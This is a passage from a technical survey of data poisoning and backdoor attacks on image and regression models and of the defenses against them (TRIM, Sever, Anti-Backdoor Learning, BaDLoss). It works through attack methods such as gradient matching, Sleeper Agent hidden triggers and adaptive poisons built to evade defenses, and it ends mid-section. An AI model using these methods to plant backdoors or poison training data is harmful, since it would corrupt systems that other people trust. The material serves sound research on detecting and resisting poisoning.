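Each poison lies five times as far out as a clean point, so it counts 25 times as much in the fit. If the first fit includes both poisons, the procedure settles at $\theta = -0.79$ and permanently discards two clean points. Starting from all the data therefore always fails here. A random start like TRIM's fails whenever the subset includes both poisons, which happens in 28 of the 45 possible subsets.

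The trimmed-loss objective itself is sound in this example. The total loss of the kept points is zero at the clean solution and 21.4 at the poisoned one, so a defender who restarted training several times and kept the result with the lowest trimmed loss would probably recover the clean solution.

Restarts don't help when the poisons have ordinary loss even under the correct model. In the earlier problem of estimating a mean in thousands of dimensions, each poison has the same loss at the true mean as an average clean point. A defender who starts at the true mean and trims the 5% of points with the highest loss therefore removes only clean data.

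### What the guarantees cover

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound for the exact solution of the trimmed problem. Suppose there are $n$ clean points and $\epsilon n$ poisons, and the defender keeps $n$ points. One option is to keep precisely the clean ones, whose average loss under their own best model is $L^*$. The best selection therefore has a total loss of at most $nL^*$. At least $(1-\epsilon)n$ of its points are clean, so the average loss on this clean subset $D'$ satisfies

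$$L(\hat{\theta}; D') \;\le\; \frac{L^*}{1-\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 20\%$, the right side is $1.25L^*$. The bound holds for any poisons, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the defense. But it applies to the global minimum, and TRIM is only guaranteed to find a local one, like the bad solution in the example. The bound also covers only training data, so decoy parameters may still be possible.

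In the 2018 experiments, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most cases, on data about drug doses, loans and house prices with up to 20% poison. Without a defense, the same attack changed the median patient's predicted dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by 139% under one type of regression. However, Jagielski and colleagues had optimized the attack against undefended regression before running it against TRIM, and they gave TRIM the number of poisons. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that TRIM depends heavily on this number, because too low an estimate leaves poisons in and too high an estimate removes useful clean data.

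Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, reported a stronger regression attack for the same poison fraction, but its objective doesn't account for TRIM either. They also argued that TRIM's running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, although Jagielski and colleagues had seen it finish within a few dozen rounds. The inconspicuous poisons in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) also got past existing regression defenses.

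Shen and Sanghavi's guarantees cover a weaker attacker, who corrupts the outputs of some points but not their inputs. For linear regression with a large enough share of clean data, they proved that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error that depends on the noise. Their separate theorem for bad points that follow a consistent rule of their own, as the two poisons in the example do, requires the first model to be closer to the correct parameters than to the parameters of that rule.

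Their experiments on neural networks were promising. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were systematically wrong, trimming raised test accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 90% for training on the clean images alone. In a backdoor test, they replaced 5% of one class with watermarked images from another class, and trimming cut the attack success rate from over 96% to at most 1.3%. But the backdoor wasn't designed to keep its loss low, and the defense worked poorly without the shortened early rounds.

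### How robust losses weight each point

A robust loss function multiplies each point's gradient by a weight that depends on how well the model currently fits that point. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a training example's label. The loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) is

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta L_q = p^q\, \nabla_\theta L_{CE}$$

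where $L_{CE} = -\log p$ is ordinary cross-entropy and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 the loss becomes cross-entropy. For larger $q$, the weight $p^q$ shrinks the gradients of badly fitted points, and the loss can't exceed $1/q$.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add a second term to cross-entropy, in which the label and the prediction swap roles. This reverse cross-entropy involves the logarithm of zero for every class other than the label, and in practice a negative constant $A$ stands in for it. The reverse term then reduces to $|A|(1-p)$. Reverse cross-entropy tolerates some label noise but learns too slowly on its own, as *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) explains, so the combined loss keeps both terms:

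$$L_{sym} = a\,L_{CE} + b\,|A|(1-p), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{sym} = (a + b|A|p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{CE}$$

The table compares a well-fitted point with a badly fitted one, using $q = 0.7$, $a = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and $A = -4$. The pull is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the label. It equals $1-p$ under cross-entropy and the weight times $1-p$ under the other two losses.

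| Loss | Weight at $p=0.9$ | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Pull at $p=0.9$ | Pull at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.093 | 0.18 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The ratio between the two pulls matters more than their size, because a smaller step size would cancel the larger numbers in the last row. Under cross-entropy, the badly fitted point pulls nine times as hard as the well-fitted one. The ratio falls to about 1.9 under generalized cross-entropy and 1.2 under symmetric cross-entropy.

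This is useful if the badly fitted point is a labeling mistake. But if that point is clean and the well-fitted point is a poison, generalized cross-entropy reduces the poison's pull by only 7% and reduces the clean point's by 80%, even though the clean point would have helped correct the model. Like trimmed training, a robust loss favors points the model already fits. It can't distinguish the two points at the start of training either, because an untrained ten-class network gives every label a probability of about 0.1.

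If the loss is bounded, the damage inequality implies that the poisons can raise the average clean loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest possible loss of one point. With 3% poison and $q = 0.7$, the limit is about 0.043, the same increase as if 3% of the clean points went from a perfect fit to the worst possible one. This limit is on the training loss, and it applies only if training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Symmetric cross-entropy has no such limit, because its cross-entropy term is unbounded.

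Both losses were designed for labeling errors, so good results on noisy labels are weak evidence that they stop poisons an attacker has made easy to fit. Huber's loss, an older robust loss, has failed even against poisons that were not designed to defeat it. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' 2018 tests, on house prices, a model trained with Huber's loss had 3.28 times the error of the undefended model.

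### Sever and the spread of gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, introduced a defense of the same name. It ignores the loss and looks for gradients that are both large and aligned. The defender trains a model as usual, computes every point's gradient at the final parameters and subtracts the average gradient $\bar{g}$. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients $g_i$ vary most. Each point's score is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

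$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar{g})^\top v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the points with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

The method works because poisons that make up a small fraction of the data need extreme gradients to move the average. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points shifts the average gradient by $\Delta$ in some direction. Each must lie about $\Delta/\epsilon$ from the clean average, so they add roughly $\epsilon(\Delta/\epsilon)^2 = \Delta^2/\epsilon$ to the variance in that direction. If the variance there is no more than $\sigma^2$, the shift is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the mean-estimation problem, the poisons moved the estimate by 2.1 standard deviations. An attacker with 3% of the data who kept the added variance below that of the clean data could move it by only about 0.17 standard deviations.

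Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. It requires at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the points to be good in two respects, at every allowed setting of the parameters:

- The variance of their gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
- Their average gradient is within $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the average over the true data distribution.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the true average loss is nearly flat, with a remaining slope of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$ plus the error of the training algorithm. The other points can be anything, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters as long as $\sigma$ stays fixed. If the loss is convex, it is close to its lowest possible value wherever it is nearly flat. A neural network's loss can also be flat at a bad model, so the guarantee is much weaker for neural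 networks.

The variance condition is the most fragile part. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions and little in the rest, which makes $\sigma$ large and the bound loose. An attacker might also hide poisons along a direction in which clean gradients already vary a lot. The experiments used a simpler filter than the one the theorem covers. This filter removes a fixed share of points in each of a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers set that share from the true poison fraction.

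"Sever: A Robust Meta-Algorithm for Stochastic Optimization" (2018) tested the Sever defense on the Enron emails against 96 settings of Koh and colleagues' attack. With 1% poison, Sever's worst-case error was 7.34%, while the baselines, which included a loss filter, had errors between 13.43% and 20.48%. The error without poison was 3%.

With 3% poison, the worst error under Sever rose to 13.53%. Sever kept the error to 7% or less on 42 of 48 attacks but did much worse on the other six. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisons correctly with zero loss, so their gradients were also zero and Sever missed them at first. They got high scores only after Sever had removed other poisons and the retrained model misfit them. A third round of filtering brought the error on all six attacks down to at most 7.4%. Poisons just inside the margin, like those of the KKT attack, can't avoid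 detection this way because their gradients are not zero.

Picking the worst of many settings is a mild form of adaptive attack, since the attack has no constraint designed to pass Sever. The attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), a later test, also lacked such a constraint. Sever greatly weakened it, which suggests that beating Sever might take an explicit limit on the singular value. Even without a defense, 3% poison lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by only 1.11 percentage points.

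In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) extended the KKT attack to neural networks. Sever weakened this attack on every model they tried. Clipping the poisons' values made the defenses less effective against them but also reduced the damage they did, which is roughly the trade-off the variance argument predicts.

### Poisons reconstructed from a malicious gradient

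Sever inspects gradients after training, while other defenses screen them at every training step. This approach comes from distributed learning, where a server combines gradients computed by many machines. Some machines may send false gradients, so the server uses a robust aggregation rule instead of a plain average. One such rule, Multi-Krum, averages only the gradients with the smallest distances to their nearest neighbors.

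In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether an attacker who can submit only training examples could do as much harm as one who sends gradients directly. At each training step, their attacker takes the current model, estimates the clean gradients from a separate dataset and computes a malicious gradient. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of a few images until their gradient resembles the malicious one, clips the pixels to valid color values and adds the images to the batch.

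The most effective malicious gradient came from an existing attack called Little is Enough:

$$g_{mal} = \bar{g} - z\,s$$

Here $s$ contains the standard deviation of the clean gradients for each parameter, and the attacker chooses $z$ to move the combined gradient as far as possible. Each entry of the malicious gradient deviates by the same modest number of standard deviations, so Multi-Krum often accepts it.

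On CIFAR-10, with poisons making up 1% of each batch, this attack made training diverge in three of four runs of a small convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and plain averaging. With 5% poison, it also sharply reduced accuracy under a version of Multi-Krum meant to tolerate 10%, which accepted about 91% of the poisons. But the accepted poisons didn't always do damage, and overall Multi-Krum made the network more robust.

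The optimizer also mattered. Under Adam, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, poisoned data never made the convolutional network collapse. With 20% poison, the three versions of the attack lowered its best validation accuracy from 67% to between 61% and 63%, and training took up to 34 passes through the data to reach that best accuracy, instead of four. When the attacker sent the malicious gradients directly, only 1% reduced the network to chance accuracy, even under Adam. Vision transformers, another type of image network, were vulnerable to the poisoned data under Adam, but only at higher poison fractions.

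The attack was also less effective when the poisons had to stay close to real images, and defenders could avoid some of the damage by keeping the best model from earlier in training. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because the attacker sees the model's parameters and submits new poisons at every step. Most poisoners must release their data before training begins. The researchers say earlier attacks on neural networks under that restriction lowered accuracy only slightly unless the attacker controlled most of the data.

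## Can a defender catch poisons by removing the points learned fastest?

Loss filters, trimmed training and robust loss functions all treat badly fitted points as suspicious. With many backdoors, however, the model fits the poisons sooner than it fits the clean data. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, once for each of nine backdoor attacks. In all nine runs, the average loss fell much faster on the triggered images than on the clean images during the first few passes through the data. In six of the runs, the average loss on the triggered images was almost zero after two passes.

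Triggers are easy to learn because triggered images typically share a similar pattern and the same label. A single association fits all of them, and their gradients mostly push the parameters the same way. Clean photographs of airplanes are harder to learn because the network has to combine many features that differ from one photograph to the next. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks and for larger poison fractions. They consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, since an attacker whose trigger is hard to learn must accept a lower success rate or add more poison.

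In attacks like these, the suspicious points are the ones with the lowest loss. A defender who discards high-loss points will keep the poisons, and trimmed-loss training will select them ahead of much of the clean data.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-loss examples early in training doesn't work well. Some poisons can still have high loss even when the average loss across poisons is low, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 triggered images. If the defender waits for the network to learn the remaining poisons, many clean images will have low loss too.

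Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap first and then uses the poisons it finds to undo the backdoor. In the 2021 experiments, training took 100 passes:

1. For the first 20 passes, the defender replaces each example's loss $L$ with $\text{sign}(L - \gamma)\,L$, where $\gamma = 0.5$. Training then lowers any loss above 0.5 and raises any loss below it. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while the network learns the triggered ones so quickly that their losses drop through it.
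2. The defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, $D_{iso}$.
3. For the next 60 passes, the network trains normally on the full dataset to regain accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, the defender minimizes the loss on the remaining data, $D_{rest}$, and maximizes it on the isolated examples, using a very small step size:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; D_{rest}) - L(\theta; D_{iso})$$

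Maximizing a loss in this way is called gradient ascent. Here it trains the network to stop giving the isolated images their labels.

The threshold $\gamma$ strongly affects the isolation step. With a simple patch trigger and 10% of the training data poisoned, only 26% of the CIFAR-10 images isolated under ordinary training were poisons, compared with 100% when $\gamma$ was 0.5.

Isolating 1% of CIFAR-10 catches only 500 images, so even if all of them are poisoned, 4,500 triggered images remain in the training data. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Gradient ascent on the same 500 images cut the success rate to 3.04%. All the triggered images depend on the same link between the trigger and one class, so breaking that link on a small sample breaks it for the rest.

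In 2021 tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, and accuracy on clean test images rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. The hardest attack to stop, which builds its trigger by combining features of existing classes, still succeeded 29.81% of the time. With 50% of the training data poisoned, ABL held the success rates of four attacks to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time, though few people would knowingly train on such a dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might force the poisons' loss above the threshold, but they didn't know how to do this without controlling the training and left the question to future work.

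Later tests showed that ABL can lower accuracy when the training data contains no poison. It always isolates some examples, so on a clean dataset it trains the network to get some of the easiest ones wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, found that ABL reduced accuracy from 91.19% to 70.35% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and from 99.33% to 83.90% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Li and colleagues had reported a loss of less than one percentage point on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The implementation may explain some of the difference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, saw a similar drop with the official code, attributed it to too large a step size during unlearning, and used a smaller one.

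### BaDLoss and the whole loss trajectory

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, recorded the losses of seven kinds of backdoor poison and found that the network learned some faster than clean data and others more slowly. Poisons from Narcissus, an attack that puts an optimized trigger on only 25 images, had higher loss than clean images until about the tenth pass through the training data and lower loss afterward.

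How hard a poison is to learn also depends on the poison fraction. One trigger, a faint pattern of random noise, was harder to learn than clean data at low fractions and easier at high ones. This may explain why Shen and Sanghavi, whose backdoor images made up only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, saw the opposite of what Li and colleagues later reported.

The defense by Alex and colleagues, BaDLoss, looks for any unusual pattern of learning, fast or slow. The defender needs a small set of training examples that are known to be clean, 250 in these experiments. The network first trains for 30% of the usual number of passes, and the defender records every example's loss after each pass. Example $i$ then has a loss trajectory, $s_i = (L_{i,1}, L_{i,2}, \dots, L_{i,t})$. Its anomaly score depends on how far this trajectory lies from the 50 nearest trajectories of known clean examples, $N(s_i)$:

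$$a_i = \sum_{g \in N(s_i)} \ln\big(\|s_i - g\|_2 + c\big)$$

The tiny constant $c$ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The defender discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

A made-up case with three passes and one known clean example shows what the distance captures:

| Example | Loss after each pass | Distance from the known clean example |
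|---|---|---|
| Known clean | 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary clean | 1.8, 1.3, 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fast poison | 0.3, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Slow poison | 3.0, 2.4, 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Slow, then fast | 2.8, 1.2, 0.1 | 1.0 |

A defender who checked losses only on the second pass would miss the last poison, because its loss then equals the clean example's. ABL ranks examples by their loss at a single point in training, and Alex and colleagues describe ABL as a special case of their method.

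They tested BaDLoss on datasets that each contained several backdoors. A large dataset scraped from the web might attract more than one attacker, and a single attacker might plant several backdoors, hoping that one survives. In the 2025 tests, poisons made up 8% to 10% of each dataset. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Dataset | Attacks at once | Average success, no defense | Average success, eight other defenses | Average success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
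|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 81.12% | 63.44% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB | 6 | 89.24% | 74.83% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette | 5 | 72.81% | 41.74% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |

The average for the other defenses is easy to beat, because several of them barely reduced the attacks' success. On Imagenette, the best rival limited the attack success rate to 24.68% and kept more clean accuracy than BaDLoss did. On GTSRB, one rival reduced the attack success rate to 9.66%, slightly better than BaDLoss, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 71.98%. BaDLoss also did less well on GTSRB against one attack at a time, with an average attack success rate of 32.70%.

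On the full ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 0.28% poison, BaDLoss cut the average success rate of five attacks from 88.57% to 15.61%. One of the attacks, a faint pattern of stripes on correctly labeled images, still worked 46% of the time.

Alex and colleagues tested a modified ABL on CIFAR-10, and the attacks succeeded 63.87% of the time. They had found gradient ascent unstable, so they deleted the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained. Deletion had worked much less well than gradient ascent in the 2021 tests, so this result is weak evidence about the original method, but it does test removing only the lowest-loss examples. The modified ABL held Narcissus to 4.99% success, but a simple patch trigger still worked 94% of the time. Alex and colleagues suggest that the attack with the lowest loss can fill the whole deleted 15%, which leaves the other attacks' poisons in the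 training data.

### How an informed attacker slows the learning

An attacker who expects these defenses wants poisons that the network learns about as fast as typical clean images. The attacker can make the trigger fainter, vary it from image to image, or put it on images that are already hard to classify. Each change makes the link between trigger and label harder to learn, which raises the poison's loss into the range of most clean images. If the link becomes too hard to learn, the poison's loss becomes unusually high or the backdoor stops working.

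In the earlier problem of estimating a mean in 5,116 dimensions, each poison's loss after refitting was about 6% below the clean average. If the clean data are normally distributed, that is about three standard deviations below the average, so a defender who removed the points with the lowest loss would catch every poison. But the attacker can match the clean average by placing the poisons only about 3% farther out.

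With a neural network, the attacker has to predict how the victim's model will learn. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a defense that separates examples by how much their loss drops during training, and an attack meant to defeat it. The attacker trains a clean surrogate model and optimizes the trigger so that poisoned images have small gradients on it and clean images have large ones. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defense, but only 1.4% of the time against this one, probably because a trigger tuned to the surrogate didn't have the same effect on the victim's model. The researchers designed this attack on their own defense, and a more determined attacker might have done better.

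Varying the trigger also has a drawback for the attacker. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested another defense against an adaptive attacker who divided the trigger into 16 patches and hid half of them at random in each training image. Many poisons escaped detection, but they were mostly the ones with a weak trigger.

Wang and colleagues succeeded by changing the labels instead of optimizing the trigger. An ordinary backdoor trigger sends every image to one class, but theirs sends images to different classes depending on what they show. A cat image with the trigger might be labeled a truck, and a ship image with the same trigger a dog. The network must recognize the original object as well as the trigger to predict the label, so the poisons are about as hard to learn as clean images. The poisons' loss dropped quickly with one target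 class, as Li and colleagues had found, but with ten it was higher than the clean images' loss.

The attack is more effective if the mapping is easy to learn. Wang and colleagues used a surrogate model to group similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave each group a target class that looked very different. In their 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, the success rate after ABL depended heavily on the poison fraction:

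| Poison fraction | Two target classes | Eight target classes | Ten target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.4% | 51.4% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.6% | 77.1% | 62.6% | 61.7% |

The attacker needs to poison about 300 of the 50,000 images (0.6%) to defeat ABL most of the time. At 0.2%, with five target classes, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time without a defense and 0.8% of the time with ABL. But it still succeeded 67.9% of the time against another defense that relies on fast learning, so ABL may have stopped these weak backdoors for some reason other than finding the poisons by their low loss.

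Using several target classes also weakens the attack. With 0.2% poison and no defense, an ordinary one-target backdoor worked 87.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a random mapping to five classes and 43.8% for ten. The optimized mapping recovered much of the loss for five classes, but the attacker still can't send every triggered image to the same class and so can't, for example, make any face pass as one particular employee's.

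Wang and colleagues did not test BaDLoss, which might catch these poisons if they were noticeably slower to learn than clean data. Alex and colleagues proposed two adaptive attacks but ran neither. In the first, the attacker adjusts the trigger's strength until the poisons' loss matches the clean average after every pass. In the second, which they dismissed as needing too much computation to be practical, the attacker optimizes the trigger directly by training a new model at each step. An attacker may not need either method, since in the multi-target attack the number of target classes and the poison fraction already change how fast the network learns the poisons.

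### What it costs to cut both tails

A defender who removes the points learned slowest gets rid of mislabeled images and slow backdoors but keeps fast ones. Removing the points learned fastest does the opposite, and removing both groups still misses poisons learned at intermediate speeds unless the defender discards many points. In the CIFAR-10 test with seven attacks, poisons made up about 8% of the data and BaDLoss discarded 40%. Even if it caught every poison, it would still have thrown away more than a third of the clean images.

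Smaller cuts were much less effective. Alex and colleagues varied the share they discarded in 2025:

| Share of CIFAR-10 discarded | Average attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% |
| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% |

Discarding 10% of the points, which is more than the share of poison, gave no protection on average. The 11.35% figure for discarding 40% differs from the 7.98% in the main results for the same setting. Most of the gap comes from the random-noise attack, which succeeded 29.69% of the time in one set of results and 6.16% in the other.

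Rare classes lose the largest share of their clean images. A network sees few examples of them, so their losses change less regularly, and BaDLoss can wrongly flag them as poisoned. On GTSRB, it discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes, which had 1,298 images each on average. In the smallest tenth, which averaged 140 images, it discarded 52.5%, leaving about 67 images per class. This damage barely changes overall accuracy, because rare classes contribute little to it. Filters that don't use the loss can have similar trouble. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that unusual but harmless examples can also get extreme scores on the features their filter uses. Alex and colleagues suggest choosing some of the known clean examples from every class, so that rare images have something similar to match, but they did not test this.

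## How does gradient matching work, and does its poison stand out by its loss?

The backdoor poisons that ABL and BaDLoss are designed to detect usually share a trigger, which a network learns at an unusual speed. An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one chosen image needs no shared trigger. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient matching, which perturbs a small set of training images so that fitting them also moves the network toward the attacker's error.

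The paper's example is a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to classify one particular suitcase as safe, and can slightly alter some training images correctly labeled "safe". The victim then trains a network from scratch, with random starting parameters. In the basic version, the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its starting parameters, the order of the training images, or the random crops and flips the victim applies to them.

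### The exact problem and its cost

Let $x_t$ be the target image and $y_{adv}$ the label the attacker wants for it. The attacker perturbs $P$ of the $n$ training images, each within the poison budget $\varepsilon_{poi}$, and leaves the other perturbations $\delta_i$ at zero:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\hat{\theta}(\delta), x_t, y_{adv}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta}(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

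This is the general poisoning problem with the loss on one image in place of the test loss. Exact gradients again require too much computation, because the attacker would have to trace a perturbation's effect through every update of the victim's training run. MetaPoison, a slightly earlier attack, traces the effect through only two training steps at a time, but it averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 ordinary passes through the training data.

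### Matching the direction of a gradient

If the attacker could add $x_t$ to the training set with the label $y_{adv}$, the victim's own training would produce the error. The clean-label restriction rules this out, but the attacker can make other images produce a similar gradient. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the target under the attacker's label and $g_p$ for the summed gradient of the poisons under their true labels:

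$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{adv}), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The attacker minimizes one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$B(\delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

Both gradients come from a surrogate model that is trained on clean data and then kept fixed. The attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels for 250 steps to lower $B$, clipping them back into the poison budget after each step.

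Take a network with only two parameters and $g_t = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Before the perturbation, the poisons' summed gradient is $(4, -2)$, and afterward it is $(2, 3)$:

$$B_{before} = 1 - \frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot (-2)}{5 \times 4.47} = 0.82, \qquad B_{after} = 1 - \frac{3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 3}{5 \times 3.61} = 0.002$$

When the victim takes a small training step of size $\eta$ against the combined gradient $g$ of all the data, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

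$$-\eta\,\langle g_t, g \rangle$$

Suppose the clean images contribute a gradient of $(-1, -1)$. Before the perturbation, the combined gradient is $(3, -3)$, its dot product with $g_t$ is $-3$, and a step with $\eta = 0.01$ raises the attacker's loss by 0.03. After the perturbation, the combined gradient is $(1, 2)$, the dot product is 11, and the same step lowers the attacker's loss by 0.11. The victim trains only on correctly labeled images, but each step also makes the network more likely to misclassify the target.

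Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, training converges to a point where the attacker's loss is flat. Alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at a single setting of the parameters, and the victim's network passes through thousands of others. In one test, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training was working against the attacker's label.

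The objective does not depend on the length of the gradients, which varies widely during training. When Geiping and colleagues matched length as well as direction, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%, although matching length worked better on very narrow networks.

### Making the poisons work on a new network

The victim's random crops and flips can ruin a carefully tuned perturbation. With ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in every trial when the victim used neither, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim used both. Applying random crops and flips to the poisons while crafting them, and computing the pixel gradients through those operations, raised the success rate to 91.25%.

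The attacker also restarts the search from eight random perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $B$. The attacker can match gradients on several surrogate models at once, which helps most when the victim's architecture is unknown. At a poison budget of 8/255, poisons crafted on ResNet-18 alone fooled VGG11, a network with a different design, in 8% of trials. Crafting them on six surrogates, two from each of three architectures, raised this to 35%.

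### Results from 2020

With a poison fraction of 1% and a budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Accuracy on other test images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Each gradient matching figure is an average over ten target images, with eight newly trained networks per target.

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images with a budget of 8/255 fooled ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and the attacker could download a trained surrogate. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. These ImageNet results come from one trained network per target, so they are less precise than the CIFAR-10 ones.

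The attacker altered 0.05% of the training images, or roughly 600. All of them come from the class whose label the attacker wants, and ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class, so the attacker altered about half of that class.

The attack didn't require the victim to use every poison. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the poisoned ImageNet data before training, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. It was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model of unknown design on their data. Even with a budget of 32/255, the attacker's label became the top prediction in only one of five runs. Adding targets also left fewer poisons for each one. With the poison fraction held at 1%, success on CIFAR-10 dropped to 36% per image for four targets.

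### Sleeper Agent

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. The trigger is a small colorful patch. In place of one target image, the attacker takes many images from a source class, adds the patch and computes their average gradient under the attacker's label:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j + p, y_{adv})$$

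Here $p$ is the patch. The poisons are correctly labeled images from the class $y_{adv}$, perturbed slightly so that their gradient matches this one. A network trained on ordinary-looking cat photographs might then classify any dog image with the patch as a cat.

This is a harder goal than a single misclassification, and plain gradient matching achieved it only 34% of the time on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Souri and colleagues perturbed the images that had the largest gradients on the surrogate, since these influence training most. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during crafting, because a surrogate trained only on clean data predicts poorly how the victim's network will respond once the poisons have begun to change it. Selecting images this way raised success to 63% on its own, retraining alone raised it to 59%, and the two together raised it to 85%.

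Those results used a poison fraction of 1% and a budget of 16/255. With only 50 poisons (0.1%), the attack worked on 25% of triggered images, and with 1% poison and a budget of 8/255, it worked on 37%. On ImageNet, it worked on 44% with 0.05% poison. Results varied greatly between class pairs, partly because a large object can dominate an image even when the patch is present.

### Poisons that survive retraining

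Two training runs on the same poisoned data can end at quite different parameters, and an attack tuned to one surrogate may fail on the other. Instead of training many surrogates, He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, look for the nearby parameters at which the attack works worst. With $Q(\theta)$ for the attacker's loss, they replace it by

$$Q^S(\theta) = \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} Q(\theta + v)$$

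Finding the exact maximum is hard, so they take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest:

$$\hat{v} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta Q(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta Q(\theta)\|_2}$$

The attacker computes the target's gradient at $\theta + \hat{v}$ and then matches the poisons to it as before. The name comes from "sharpness", which is how quickly a loss rises when the parameters change slightly. If the attacker's loss stays low throughout the surrogate's neighborhood, a victim's network that ends up nearby is more likely to make the intended error. The victim's network isn't guaranteed to end up there, since the method doesn't search other architectures or distant solutions.

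He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data:

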